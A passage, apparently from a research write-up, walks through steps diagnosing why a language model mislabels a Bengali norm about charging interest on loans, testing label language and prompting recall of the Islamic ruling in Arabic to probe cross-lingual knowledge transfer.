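4. With the labels in English and the rest of the prompt in Bengali, it still answers Normal, so the Bengali label word is not the cause.
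5. The researcher asks the model to recall the Islamic rule on loans in Arabic before it labels the Bengali norm. It states the ban and answers Expected. The model had stored the ruling but could not use it in Bengali.

If the model had labelled charging interest Taboo in Bengali at the third step, its knowledge of the ban would have extended to that language. Its original error would then be about the difference between what Islam encourages and what it only permits, and a clearer definition of "Expected" would be more likely to help than supplying the ruling.
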